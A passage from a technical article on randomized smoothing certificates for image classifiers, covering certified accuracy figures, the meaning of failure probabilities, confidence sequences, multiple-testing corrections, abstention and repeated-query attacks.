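|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 500 | 67% | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 1,000 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
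| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 500 | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 100 | 79% | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures at every radius above zero, but they tested only 100 images. With so few, a result of 74 percent is compatible with a true figure between about 64 and 82 percent, so it may not be a real improvement on 71.1 percent. The lead at radius 1.5, however, is much too large to be due to chance.

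On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 43 percent in 2019 to 65.5 percent with the method of Carlini and colleagues after fine-tuning. At radius 1.0, it rose from 22 percent to 46.6 percent, which Hedayatnia and colleagues achieved.

Certified accuracy can be misleading when reported without ordinary accuracy. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026), which applies PixelDP to newer networks, points out that a classifier that always returns the same class is robust at every radius. If 90 percent of a hospital's X-rays show healthy lungs, a useless program that always answers "healthy" has a certified accuracy of 90 percent.

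### Choosing the noise for each image

Using the same σ for every image is wasteful, since some images remain recognizable under much more noise than others. But an engineer can't simply pick the best σ for each image, because the proof compares the votes at x and x + δ under the same noise, and adding δ might change the σ the program picks.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, solve this with two smoothed networks. The first chooses σ, and CERTIFY gives a radius within which that choice can't change. The second classifies the image using that σ and gets its own radius. The certificate is the smaller of the two radii. Each step has a failure probability of α/2, so the total is at most α. They report gains over earlier methods on ImageNet of 8.6 percent at radius 0.5, 17.1 percent at 1.0 and 9.1 percent at 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the extra network increases the computing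 time for a prediction by about 60 percent.

### Combining smoothing with Lipschitz limits

Some recent figures come from a different kind of certificate and aren't directly comparable. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) add randomness inside a network whose scores can change only at a limited rate. They report 55.6 percent on ImageNet at radius 0.5 and 40.7 percent at radius 1.0, both with σ = 0.25. With its usual settings, CERTIFY can't return a radius above 0.95 at that noise level. The paper also derives a certificate from the limit on how fast the scores can change. Its radius is a quarter of the top class's lead over the runner-up, after averaging over the network's internal randomness.

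*LipNeXt* (2026) drops the noise and relies only on such a limit, in networks with up to billions of parameters. It argues that a deterministic guarantee is preferable because smoothing needs thousands of runs of the network for each image, and because even a false-certificate rate below 0.1 percent is too high where security is critical. The first objection is weaker for a network like the one that takes 6 seconds per image. The seriousness of the second depends on how hard it is to make α smaller.

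## How much does each extra nine of confidence cost?

An extra nine of confidence reduces the certified radius only slightly. When all 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label, the certified radius is 3.81σ at 99.9 percent confidence and 3.74σ at 99.99 percent, a loss of about 2 percent. A supplier who finds a false-certificate rate of 0.1 percent too high can lower it to one in a million and still certify 3.64σ. Certifying a much larger radius requires far more noisy copies than adding a nine of confidence does.

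### Why confidence is cheap and radius is not

When all n noisy samples get the same class, the lower bound α^(1/n) on that class's probability still allows other classes a share of about ln(1/α)/n of the noise. Each extra nine adds 2.3 to ln(1/α), which is 6.9 at 99.9 percent confidence. With n = 100,000, going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent therefore raises this share by a third, from 0.0069 to 0.0092 percent. The radius changes by a smaller proportion, because it depends on the share t through Φ⁻¹(1 − t), which grows only roughly like √(2 ln(1/t)) when t is small.

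The table gives the certified radius for a unanimous vote, in multiples of σ.

| Noisy copies | 99.9 percent confidence | 99.99 percent | 99.9999 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.35 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 2.36 | 2.21 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 3.11 | 2.99 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 3.74 | 3.64 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35 | 4.28 | 4.19 |

To keep the radius at 3.81σ, a tester needs about 33,000 more unanimous copies for each extra nine, so 200,000 copies are enough for 99.9999 percent confidence. At a fixed confidence level, increasing the number of copies from 1,000 to a million less than doubles the radius, from 2.46σ to 4.35σ.

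An extra nine reduces the radius more when there are few copies, by about 10 percent with 100 of them. It reduces the radius less when the vote is split. With 99,000 votes out of 100,000, the radius falls only from 2.290σ to 2.283σ, because the 1,000 dissenting votes limit it far more than the choice of α does. Cohen and colleagues varied α on ImageNet and found that certified accuracy is "not very sensitive" to it.

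### The ceiling and the cliff

The radii in the table are also upper limits, since a unanimous vote gives the largest possible radius. At 99.9 percent confidence, a radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 unanimous copies, which Cohen and colleagues round to 10⁵. A radius of 5σ requires about 24 million, which would take more than seven hours per ImageNet photograph at the speed they report. Even with 100,000 copies each, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026).

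In published graphs of certified accuracy against radius, the curve declines gradually and then drops to zero at the ceiling, because all images with a unanimous vote get the same radius. Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, reports an extreme case with 100 copies per image. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy with the standard bounds is 58.2 percent at a radius of 1.25σ and zero at 1.5σ. The zero means only that 100 copies can't certify that radius, and an attack at that distance may well fail on every one of those images.

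### Why the Clopper-Pearson bound is too cautious

Some of the lost radius is due to the Clopper-Pearson lower bound, which usually has a less than α chance of exceeding the true success probability p. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) illustrates this with two trials at 95 percent confidence. The lower bound on p is 0 after no successes, 0.025 after one and 0.224 after two.

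If p is just below 0.224, an error requires two successes, which have a probability of p², or about 5 percent. If p is 0.1, that probability is only 1 percent. If p is above 0.224, an error is impossible. Two trials can produce only zero, one or two successes, so there are only three possible bounds, and they can't give an error rate of exactly 5 percent for every p.

Likewise, with 100,000 noisy copies, the procedure can't issue a false certificate if the true probability of the top class is above 99.993 percent, even though α allows one in every 1,000 runs.

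Voráček uses up the rest of the allowance by drawing an extra random number W, uniform between 0 and 1, an idea that goes back to a 1950 paper by Stevens. After k successes, the new bound is the value of p for which

P(more than k successes) + W · P(exactly k successes) = α

With W = 1, this is the Clopper-Pearson bound. Any smaller W gives a higher bound. In the two-trial example with a true p of 0.5, two successes occur in 25 percent of runs. The bound is then √(0.05/W), which is above 0.5 if W is below 0.2. The bound therefore exceeds the true p in 0.25 × 0.2 = 5 percent of runs, exactly the allowed rate. The error rate is also exactly 5 percent for every other p between 0 and 1, and Voráček proves that no other bound at the same confidence level does better.

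For a unanimous vote, the formula gives (α/W)^(1/n). With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, a mid-range draw of W = 0.5 raises the radius from 3.81σ to 3.84σ, a gain of less than 1 percent. Images with unanimous votes no longer all get the same radius, so the sharp drop becomes gradual.

### A certificate that depends on an extra draw

If W is 0.01, the radius for a unanimous vote is 4.07σ, the same as the Clopper-Pearson bound would give at 90 percent confidence. If W is below 0.001, the lower bound is 1 and the radius is infinite, whatever the network. Exact coverage makes this unavoidable, because the procedure must err 0.1 percent of the time even when p is extremely close to 1. The 99.9 percent confidence is correct as an average over all draws of W, but someone who knows that W was 0.01 has good reason to treat the certificate as a 90 percent one.

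Statisticians have long had doubts about such intervals. Kabaila (2013), in *On randomized confidence intervals for the binomial probability*, reviews two standard objections, that two scientists with the same data will get different intervals and that a number unrelated to the problem influences the result. Kabaila adds a third objection, that many statisticians would treat W as fixed once they know it, which leads back to an interval without randomization.

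The objection about the two scientists is weaker for smoothing, because two engineers who certify the same image already draw different noise. But a supplier who controls W could redraw it until the radius looks good. Kabaila considers having a reputable organisation issue the number through a website that permanently lists every draw, which would reveal any redrawing.

In 1987, Korn proposed deriving the extra number from the order in which successes and failures occur, so that the same data always give the same interval. This doesn't help when the votes are unanimous, because only one order is possible and Korn's method returns the Clopper-Pearson bound.

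### Stopping when the answer is clear

Often a tester only wants to know whether an image is robust at one chosen radius r. The certificate then requires the top class's probability to be above Φ(r/σ), which is 69 percent for r = 0.5 and σ = 1. If the true probability is 99 percent, a few dozen copies would usually be enough to show that it is above 69 percent. But the tester can't stop early, because the Clopper-Pearson bound requires fixing the number of copies in advance. A tester who is still undecided after 100,000 copies also can't just add more and test again, because the first test has already used up α.

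A confidence sequence solves both problems. It gives a bound after every copy, and with probability at least 1 − α all the bounds are correct at once, so the tester can stop at any time. Voráček constructs such sequences in two ways.

The simpler construction computes a new bound each time the number of copies doubles. The check at 2^k copies gets a failure probability of α/(k(k+1)), which is α/2 at 2 copies, α/6 at 4 and α/12 at 8. These never add up to more than α, however long the test runs, because 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1) and the intermediate terms cancel. At 131,072 copies the allowance is only α/306, but the certified radius depends only weakly on the allowance. With ordinary Clopper-Pearson bounds, a unanimous vote at that point certifies a radius of 3.73σ, compared with 3.88σ if the tester had committed to 131,072 copies from the start.

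The other construction uses an imaginary gambler who bets against a candidate value of p. The gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each copy, divides everything between "stop sign" and "any other class". A winning stake on "stop sign" pays 1/p times its size, and a winning stake on "any other class" pays 1/(1 − p) times its size. If p is the true probability, the game is fair, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at one unit. By Ville's inequality, the chance of *ever* reaching 1/α units in a fair game is at most α. Once the gambler has 1,000 units, the tester can therefore reject p with 99.9 percent confidence, no matter how many copies it took.

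A good gambler bets according to the results so far. After H "stop sign" results in t copies, the gambler stakes a share of (H + ½)/(t + 1) on "stop sign". The added constants keep the gambler from staking everything on one side and going bankrupt. The stakes don't depend on p, so the same series of bets can test every candidate value of p, and the program only has to find the range of values it can't yet reject.

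For r = 0.5 and σ = 1, the gambler has to refute the claim that the probability of "stop sign" is at most 69 percent. This takes 25 copies if every copy gives "stop sign". A test with the number of copies fixed in advance would need 19, so being able to stop at any time requires six more.

On CIFAR-10, Voráček compared both constructions with an earlier adaptive method by Horváth and colleagues. That method tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000 copies, and gives each stage a quarter of α. The table shows the average number of copies needed to decide whether an image is certifiable, for one network and for a retrained version of it.

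| Network and radius | Horváth and colleagues | Growing sample sizes | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network, 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| First network, 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| First network, 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |
| Retrained, 0.5 | 4,150 | 2,665 | 2,206 |
| Retrained, 1.25 | 2,266 | 1,674 | 1,665 |
| Retrained, 2 | 4,760 | 3,717 | 3,932 |

In these experiments, the sample grew by 10 percent between checks instead of doubling. The betting method needed 3.7 times fewer copies than the earlier method in the best case and 1.2 times fewer in the worst. The tester gets no guarantee for any radius beyond r, because sampling stops as soon as r is settled.

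The betting method saves less when the tester wants a precise estimate. It needed an average of 47,215 copies to narrow the interval for the top class's probability to a width of 0.02, and 199,771 to narrow it to 0.01.

Ville's inequality is also useful for systems that run indefinitely. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) applies it to a control system in operation. The method tests many candidate safety margins at once and keeps the probability of any false certification below a chosen limit.

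### Certifying with fewer copies

A tester can also keep the same confidence level with fewer copies by accepting a smaller radius. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, measured how much the radius shrank on the networks of Cohen and colleagues. Going from 10,000 copies to 1,000 reduced the average radius by 13 to 19 percent on CIFAR-10 and by 18 to 30 percent on ImageNet, depending on σ. Going to 100 copies, the hundredfold reduction in the title, cut the radius by about half.

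They also derive a rule of thumb for the average radius, as a share of what unlimited copies would give:

1 − 1.64·z/√n

Here z is 3.09 at 99.9 percent confidence and 3.72 at 99.99 percent. With 1,000 copies, the share is 84 and 81 percent, respectively. With 100 copies, it is 49 and 39 percent. The rule uses a bell-curve approximation, so it is suitable for planning a test but not for issuing a certificate. Their algorithm also chooses the class and counts its votes on the same copies, so a rigorous version would need a separate batch of copies to choose the class.

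Keeping the sample small matters most for large models, because each run is slow. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend the method to models that answer questions about images. Another model, called an oracle, labels each answer as harmful or harmless, and the certificate covers the majority label. They prove that the usual lower bound stays valid as long as the oracle is wrong less than half the time. However, the proof assumes that the oracle is as likely to mislabel a harmful answer as a harmless one. If the oracle instead labels 20 percent of harmful answers as harmless and makes no other mistakes, then when only 45 percent of answers are truly harmless, it will label 56 percent as harmless, and the certificate can be for the wrong label.

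*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reduces certification to a single run, plus 50 runs to choose the label. To do this, it replaces the guarantee for each image with a limit, α, on the average rate of false approvals over many inputs. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, with α set to 5 percent, it certified 56 percent of images, compared with 70 percent for smoothing with 2,000 runs.

### Dividing α among several classes

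CERTIFY assigns all the remaining probability to the runner-up class. A tester can instead compute an upper bound on the runner-up's probability, but must then split α between this bound and the lower bound on the top class's probability. In Voráček's experiment on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, this raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61.

In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) argue that giving each of the two bounds α/2 is an error. The tester doesn't know in advance which class is the runner-up, so in their view α must be divided among all the classes, 1,000 of them on ImageNet. To divide α by a smaller number, they use a first batch of copies to sort the classes into groups. The top class and the runner-up each get their own group, and the remaining classes share one. If the shared group has more votes than the runner-up,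 its class with the most votes moves to a group of its own, and so on. This usually produces three to five groups, and α is divided by the number of groups. In their tests with 10,000 copies, the method roughly matched the better of CERTIFY's bound and the full division by the number of classes, and sometimes beat both.

Their objection seems too strong if the tester picks the top class from separate copies, as CERTIFY does. The true runner-up is one fixed class, and its upper bound fails with probability at most α/2. The rival with the most votes has an upper bound at least as high, so using that bound is safe. In any case, the number by which the tester divides α makes little difference to the radius. For 10,000 unanimous copies and α = 0.001, the radius is 3.17σ when α is divided by two, 3.15σ by four, and 2.99σ by 1,000.

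Liang avoids dividing α by estimating the gap between the top two classes directly. With 100 copies on CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy by a relative 0.3 to 5.5 percent at radii up to 1.25σ. Liang also reports a certified accuracy of 53.8 percent at every radius listed from 1.5σ to 2.25σ, where the standard method certifies no images. But 100 votes are too few to certify such radii with high confidence. An image whose true radius is just below 2.25σ can produce 100 unanimous votes about 29 percent of the time, and each of those runs would give a false certificate.

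## What does a 0.1 percent failure probability mean for one certificate and for thousands?

A failure probability α of 0.1 percent limits how often CERTIFY, the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues, issues a false certificate over many runs. It isn't the probability that any one certificate is false. Suppose CERTIFY has drawn its noise and returned "stop sign" with a radius of 0.57. Nothing random remains, because either some perturbation shorter than 0.57 changes the smoothed classifier's prediction or none does.

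### One certificate is either true or false

The confidence level describes how often a procedure gives correct results, not the probability that a particular result is correct. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call confusing the two the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy". Their simplest counterexample is a procedure that takes two measurements of an unknown quantity. If the first measurement is larger, the procedure returns an interval containing every number, and otherwise it returns an empty interval. Before anyone measures, the interval has a 50 percent chance of containing the true value. Afterwards, anyone who sees the interval knows whether it contains the true value, because it includes either every number or none.

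Similarly, Voráček's randomized bound occasionally gives an infinite radius. The procedure has a 99.9 percent confidence level, but this certificate is false for any smoothed classifier that doesn't give the same answer for every input.

Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, rejected the idea that the confidence level is the probability that a particular computed interval is right. He thought it justified a policy of always acting as if the computed interval were right, because someone who does so will seldom be wrong in the long run. This suits a company that certifies thousands of images, but a driver who cares about one stop sign may want a guarantee about that sign. Misreadings are common even among people with statistical training. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence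 intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found widespread errors in every group, including researchers and statistics teachers.

### What a Bayesian would need

A Bayesian can speak of the probability that this certificate is true, but needs a prior, which says how probable robustness was before the test. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of robustness after a certificate = odds before × P(certificate if robust) / P(certificate if not robust)

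The failure probability α limits only the last of these terms. The rule can't give an answer without the odds before the test.

The probability that a particular certificate is false depends on the prior, and only sometimes matches the 0.1 percent failure probability. Suppose a Bayesian starts by treating every value of pA, the probability of the top class under noise, as equally likely. After 100,000 unanimous votes, the probability that pA is below the Clopper-Pearson bound is almost exactly 0.1 percent. But if only 1 percent of similar images are robust at the certified radius, and the others fall just short, the probability that a certificate is false can be as high as 9 percent.

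The statistician Arthur Bowley raised this objection when Neyman presented his theory of confidence intervals. Applied to a certificate, the objection is that we know only that either the certificate is true or something improbable has happened. To judge which is more likely, we need a prior, which confidence intervals were supposed to make unnecessary.

### When false certificates pile up

The 9 percent also has a meaning without Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a tester tries to certify 10,000 images at one chosen radius. Of these, 100 are robust by a comfortable margin, and all get certificates. The other 9,900 lie just below the threshold, so each has up to a 0.1 percent chance of getting a false certificate. On average, this produces up to about 10 false certificates alongside the 100 true ones, so up to about 9 percent of the certificates issued are false. If none of the images were robust,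 every certificate issued would be false.

CERTIFY's guarantee holds in both cases. α limits false certificates as a share of all runs, including those that end without a certificate. A buyer who sees only the certificates doesn't know how many runs there were.

The failure probability is usually far below 0.1 percent, because only images right at the threshold have a risk that high. For a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.5, the theorem requires pA to be above 84.13 percent. To establish this with 100,000 copies, the tester needs about 84.49 percent of the votes. The table shows how often an image that isn't robust enough reaches that share by luck. Its first column gives the radius the theorem would return if pA were known exactly.

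| Radius from the exact pA | Chance of a certificate at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Just below 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.498 | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.495 | About 1 in 9 million |
| 0.49 | Less than 1 in a trillion |

Hoeffding's inequality explains the steep fall. The chance that the observed share exceeds the true one by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²), which shrinks exponentially with the number of copies n and even faster with the gap ε. Voráček uses the same inequality for the opposite error, failing to certify a robust image. If the true share is 50 percent and the threshold is 40 percent, the probability of that error with 1,000 copies is at most about 2 in a billion.

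If the 9,900 images had radii spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the expected number of false certificates would be about 0.013 instead of 10. We have no particular reason to expect the radii of ordinary photographs to cluster just below a threshold, though someone who knows the network could select images whose radii do.

The error falls more slowly near the largest radius that CERTIFY can return. An image with a radius of 3.7σ gets 100,000 unanimous votes about once in 48,000 runs, and CERTIFY then returns a certificate for 3.81σ.

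### Correcting the accuracy of a whole test set

Certified accuracy counts certificates, and a few of those may be false. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their published figures "approximate" and give a formula that turns them into a guaranteed minimum. Let Y be the number of test images, out of m, that CERTIFY classifies correctly and certifies at the chosen radius. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the true certified accuracy on those m images is at least

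(Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α)·ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)) / (1 − α)

The formula comes from a limit on the number of false certificates. An image whose certificate would be false gets one with probability at most α, so 500 images yield at most 0.5 false certificates on average. The two terms with ρ allow for the number to exceed its average by chance. They come from Bernstein's inequality, which gives a tighter limit than Hoeffding's when the variance is small, as it is for rare errors.

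For the ImageNet result of 49 percent at radius 0.5, m is 500, and α and ρ are both 0.001. In percentage points, the calculation is

(49 − 0.10 − 0.53 − 0.46) / 0.999 ≈ 48.0

So the true certified accuracy on these 500 images is at least 48.0 percent, with 99.9 percent confidence. An exact binomial calculation raises this bound to 48.4 percent, because it shows with the same confidence that at most three of the 245 certificates are false.

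The correction shrinks as the test set grows. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, it lowers certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 43 percent to 42.8 percent. Cohen and colleagues found the difference negligible on ImageNet too and left the correction out of their main results.

Having only 500 photographs matters much more. Even if every certificate were true, the certified accuracy on a random sample of this size could easily be about 4 percentage points above or below the figure for all photographs from the same source (at 95 percent confidence), and reducing α would not narrow this margin.

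### Making every certificate true at once

A buyer may want assurance that none of the certificates is false. By the union bound, the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities, which is Nα for N certificates. At α = 0.001, this bound is 50 percent for 500 certificates. For 10,000 certificates it exceeds 100 percent, so it provides no guarantee.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which runs each of N certifications with a failure probability of α/N. By the union bound, the probability that any of them fails is then at most α, even if the errors are related. With 100,000 copies per image, the correction reduces the radius only slightly. For a unanimous vote, it falls from 3.81σ to 3.65σ for 500 images and to 3.53σ for a million.

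The correction raises the required share of votes more when there are few noisy copies and very many predictions, as in segmentation, where a network classifies every pixel. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) certifies street scenes of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels from only 100 noisy copies. A pixel gets a certificate if its top class has a probability above 75 percent, which gives a radius of 0.17 at σ = 0.25. Certifying one pixel takes 89 of the 100 votes, but a Bonferroni correction for all 2.1 million pixels raises this to 98 votes per pixel.

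Fischer and colleagues mainly use the Holm correction, which is never stricter than Bonferroni. It tests the pixels in order, starting with the one that has the strongest evidence. The first must pass at α/N, the next at α/(N − 1), and so on until one fails. The requirement loosens slightly with each pass, so in the street scene 97 votes are enough once about 77 percent of the pixels have passed. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) also recommends Holm over Bonferroni where the method allows it.

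The program abstains on pixels that don't pass, so one unstable pixel can't invalidate the certificate for the whole scene. In one setting, it correctly classified and certified 88 percent of pixels and abstained on 6 percent. An ordinary network without certificates classified 96 percent correctly. Fischer and colleagues also describe a version for users who can accept a few errors, which limits the probability of k or more false certificates.

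### Picking the best result afterwards

The stated confidence level also no longer holds if the tester keeps the best of several attempts. An engineer who runs CERTIFY at three noise levels and reports only the largest radius may be wrong in up to 0.3 percent of cases instead of 0.1. Morey and colleagues similarly note that the shortest of several 50 percent confidence intervals tends to contain the true value less than 50 percent of the time. The chosen certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier with that noise level, so it does not apply if the car uses a different one.

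The same problem affects published tables that give the best σ for each radius. If the guaranteed minimum for each of three accuracy figures holds with 99.9 percent confidence, the minimum for the best of them holds with only 99.7 percent. Dividing ρ by three restores 99.9 percent confidence and lowers the ImageNet minimum from 48.0 to 47.8 percent.

That loss is small, but such tables can also mislead by combining results from different classifiers, which no correction fixes. Cohen and colleagues report 49 percent at radius 0.5 and 19 percent at radius 2.0, but no single classifier achieves both. The classifier with noise level σ = 0.25 can't certify anything beyond radius 0.95, and the one with σ = 1.0 certifies only 38 percent at radius 0.5. Their summary table lists σ = 0.5 for radius 2.0, though the largest possible radius at that noise level is 1.9. Their detailed results show that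 the 19 percent comes from the classifier with σ = 1.0, whose ordinary accuracy is 44 percent, not the 57 percent listed in the summary table.

Rerunning CERTIFY on the same image until it returns a certificate weakens the guarantee most. For an image just below the threshold, the chance of at least one false certificate is about 10 percent after 100 runs and 50 percent after 693. A tester who may want to continue can use a confidence sequence, which stays valid however long sampling continues. Otherwise, the tester has to fix the number of attempts in advance and divide the allowed failure probability, α, among them.

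### The classifier in use can abstain

CERTIFY is too slow to run on every camera image. For everyday predictions, Cohen and colleagues use a faster procedure called PREDICT, which gives no radius. It runs the base classifier on, for example, 100 noisy copies of the image and compares the two classes with the most votes. PREDICT abstains if a fair coin could plausibly have produced a split that uneven. With α = 0.001 and all 100 votes going to two classes, it needs a split of at least 67 to 33 to give an answer.

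PREDICT has its own failure probability. With probability at least 1 − α, it either abstains or returns the smoothed classifier's true prediction. If both procedures use α = 0.001, the chance that CERTIFY overstates the radius or a given call to PREDICT returns a wrong answer is at most 0.2 percent.

On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT behaved as follows.

| Noisy copies | Correct label | Wrong label | Abstained |
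|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Using 10,000 copies instead of 100 lowers the abstention rate by 11 percentage points, of which 4 become correct answers and 7 become wrong ones. Almost all the wrong answers here are the smoothed classifier's own mistakes, which PREDICT reproduces. One prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies and 15 seconds with 10,000.

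Published figures like these should include the abstentions. Counting only the images that got an answer would raise the 65 percent to 74 percent. *Robust Privacy* (2026) likewise warns that hiding abstentions overstates a certified guarantee, because an image that fails certification has no radius.

An attacker can cause abstentions. A perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius can't change the smoothed classifier's prediction, but it may reduce the winning class to just over half of the votes. PREDICT will then nearly always abstain, so the car gets no answer even though the certificate is still true.

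Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a clear lead. For example, if at least 80 percent of the noisy copies still give "stop sign", PREDICT abstains less than 0.1 percent of the time when it uses 100 copies. For the certificate with a radius of 0.57, the share is guaranteed to stay at or above 80 percent only for perturbations up to about 0.36.

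A system that can abstain needs a fallback, such as a human operator or a slower program. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) shows that an attacker can exploit this reliance on a fallback by tampering with a network's training so that certification fails whenever an input contains a hidden trigger. The experiments used deterministic certifiers, but the danger is the same for any system whose fallback can't handle many cases at once.

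### A thousand tries at the same image

PREDICT draws new noise for every query, so an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and hope for an unlucky draw. If each query has a 0.1 percent chance of a wrong answer, the chance of at least one in 1,000 queries is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 percent

That figure is a worst case. When two classes are almost tied and PREDICT uses 100 noisy copies, the wrong class wins by enough for PREDICT to return it in only about 0.04 percent of queries, which lowers the figure to 35 percent. PREDICT also abstains on more than 99.9 percent of these queries, so counting abstentions would probably reveal the attack. If the network has an 80 percent chance of classifying each noisy copy correctly, the chance of a wrong answer is too small to matter even after billions of queries.

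In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this weakness the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. They tested smoothing on CIFAR-10 with a plain majority vote that never abstains. At every number of copies they tried, including 100, the randomized version was less robust to repeated queries than a version that used the same noise each time.

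One defence is to lower α to suit the expected number of queries. To keep the total risk over 1,000 queries at 0.1 percent, PREDICT can use α = 0.000001, which raises the number of votes it needs from 67 out of 100 to 75. PREDICT then abstains more often, and the defence works only if the system limits how many queries someone can make.

Lucas and colleagues recommend reusing the same noise for every query, so that resubmitting an image always gives the same answer. But PREDICT's guarantee assumes that the noise is independent of the image. An attacker who knows the fixed noise can search for an image whose noisy copies produce the wrong majority vote. When Lucas and colleagues used PGD to attack the fixed-noise and fresh-noise versions, the two were about equally robust with roughly five or more copies. This is encouraging evidence, but it comes from one attack and doesn't restore the guarantee.

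## What does the figure mean when it covers a population of inputs or prompts?

A percentage for a population is an average over inputs drawn at random from a stated source. Readers can use it to predict how many of the next thousand photographs or prompts from that source a system will handle well, but not which ones. A certificate for one stop-sign photograph doesn't extend to the next photograph.

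A tester can estimate certified accuracy on new images by certifying a random sample and treating each image as an independent trial. Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49 percent at radius 0.5 on 500 ImageNet photographs. If those photographs are a random sample, certified accuracy on all photographs from the same source is at least about 42 percent, with 99.9 percent confidence.

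### Random images with random noise

*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) proposes a global measure called tower robustness. It is the probability that the network correctly classifies a randomly drawn labelled image after a random perturbation from the norm ball around it. By the "tower law" of probability, this equals the chance of a correct answer under noise, averaged over all images. An image that is correctly classified and has a worst-case certificate counts as 100 percent in this average, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on tower robustness. A tester can therefore run a deterministic verifier first and use random noise only on the images it leaves undecided.

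For each image, Mu and Lim test whether the network errs on at most a share κ of the perturbations. An exact binomial test gives the chance of seeing so few errors if the true share were κ, and the image passes if this chance is at most α. With their default of 10 percent for both, 22 draws without an error are enough. If a share P of all images would pass, tower robustness is at least

(1 − κ)(P − α) / (1 + α)

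The formula subtracts α for images that pass by chance, and the factor 1 − κ allows for errors on images that should pass. The plus sign in the divisor comes from a mistake in the derivation. The divisor should be 1 − α, which would give a higher bound, so the published formula is valid but more conservative than necessary.

Mu and Lim compared six training methods on the 10,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the method of Robey and colleagues had the highest lower bound, just over 90.6 percent, and training on PGD attacks came second at slightly over 80 percent. These figures must come from smaller values of κ and α than the defaults, because at the defaults the formula can't exceed 74 percent even if every image passes. The ranking is also a poor guide to resistance to attackers, because the method of Robey and colleagues gives almost no protection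 against them.

The 10,000 images are a sample, but Mu and Lim use the observed share of passes without a margin for sampling error. A simpler test avoids this problem by drawing one perturbation for each of 10,000 random images. Each result is then an independent trial whose success probability is exactly the tower robustness. If the network gets 9,200 right, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound is 91.1 percent at 99.9 percent confidence. But the same figure could come from a network that fails on a few perturbations of every image or from one that always fails on a few images.

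### A set of labels instead of one

The segmentation method of Hashemi and colleagues used conformal inference to cover random perturbations of one image. Conformal prediction more often covers future images. It returns a set of labels, such as "stop sign" and "speed limit", and guarantees that the set includes the true label for, say, 90 percent of future images. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, describe the standard procedure, which with 1,000 calibration images works as follows:

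1. Set aside 1,000 labelled images that the network never saw in training.
2. Give each image a score for how badly its true label fits, such as one minus the probability that the network assigns to that label.
3. Sort the scores and take the 901st smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new image, score every possible label and return those at or below the threshold.

The proof only involves counting. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 1,000, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The set includes the true label if the score takes one of the first 901 places, which has a probability of 901/1,001, or just over 90 percent. This holds however bad the network is, although a bad network produces large sets.

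This coverage is an average over both images and calibration sets. If one photograph in ten shows a road at night, the procedure could cover 94.4 percent of the daytime photographs and only 50 percent of the nighttime ones, and still average about 90 percent. With one particular calibration set of 1,000 images, the true coverage will usually be between 88 and 92 percent. A prediction set that contains every label always includes the true one, so a coverage figure means little without the average size of the prediction sets.

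### Coverage under attack

An attacker breaks the counting argument, because an altered image no longer comes from the same source as the calibration images. The perturbation can push the true label's score above the threshold. In 2022, Gendler and colleagues published a method called RSCP that limits this effect with randomized smoothing. They average each score over Gaussian noise. By the same bell-curve argument as for votes, a perturbation of length ε can raise an average score s (between 0 and 1) to at most

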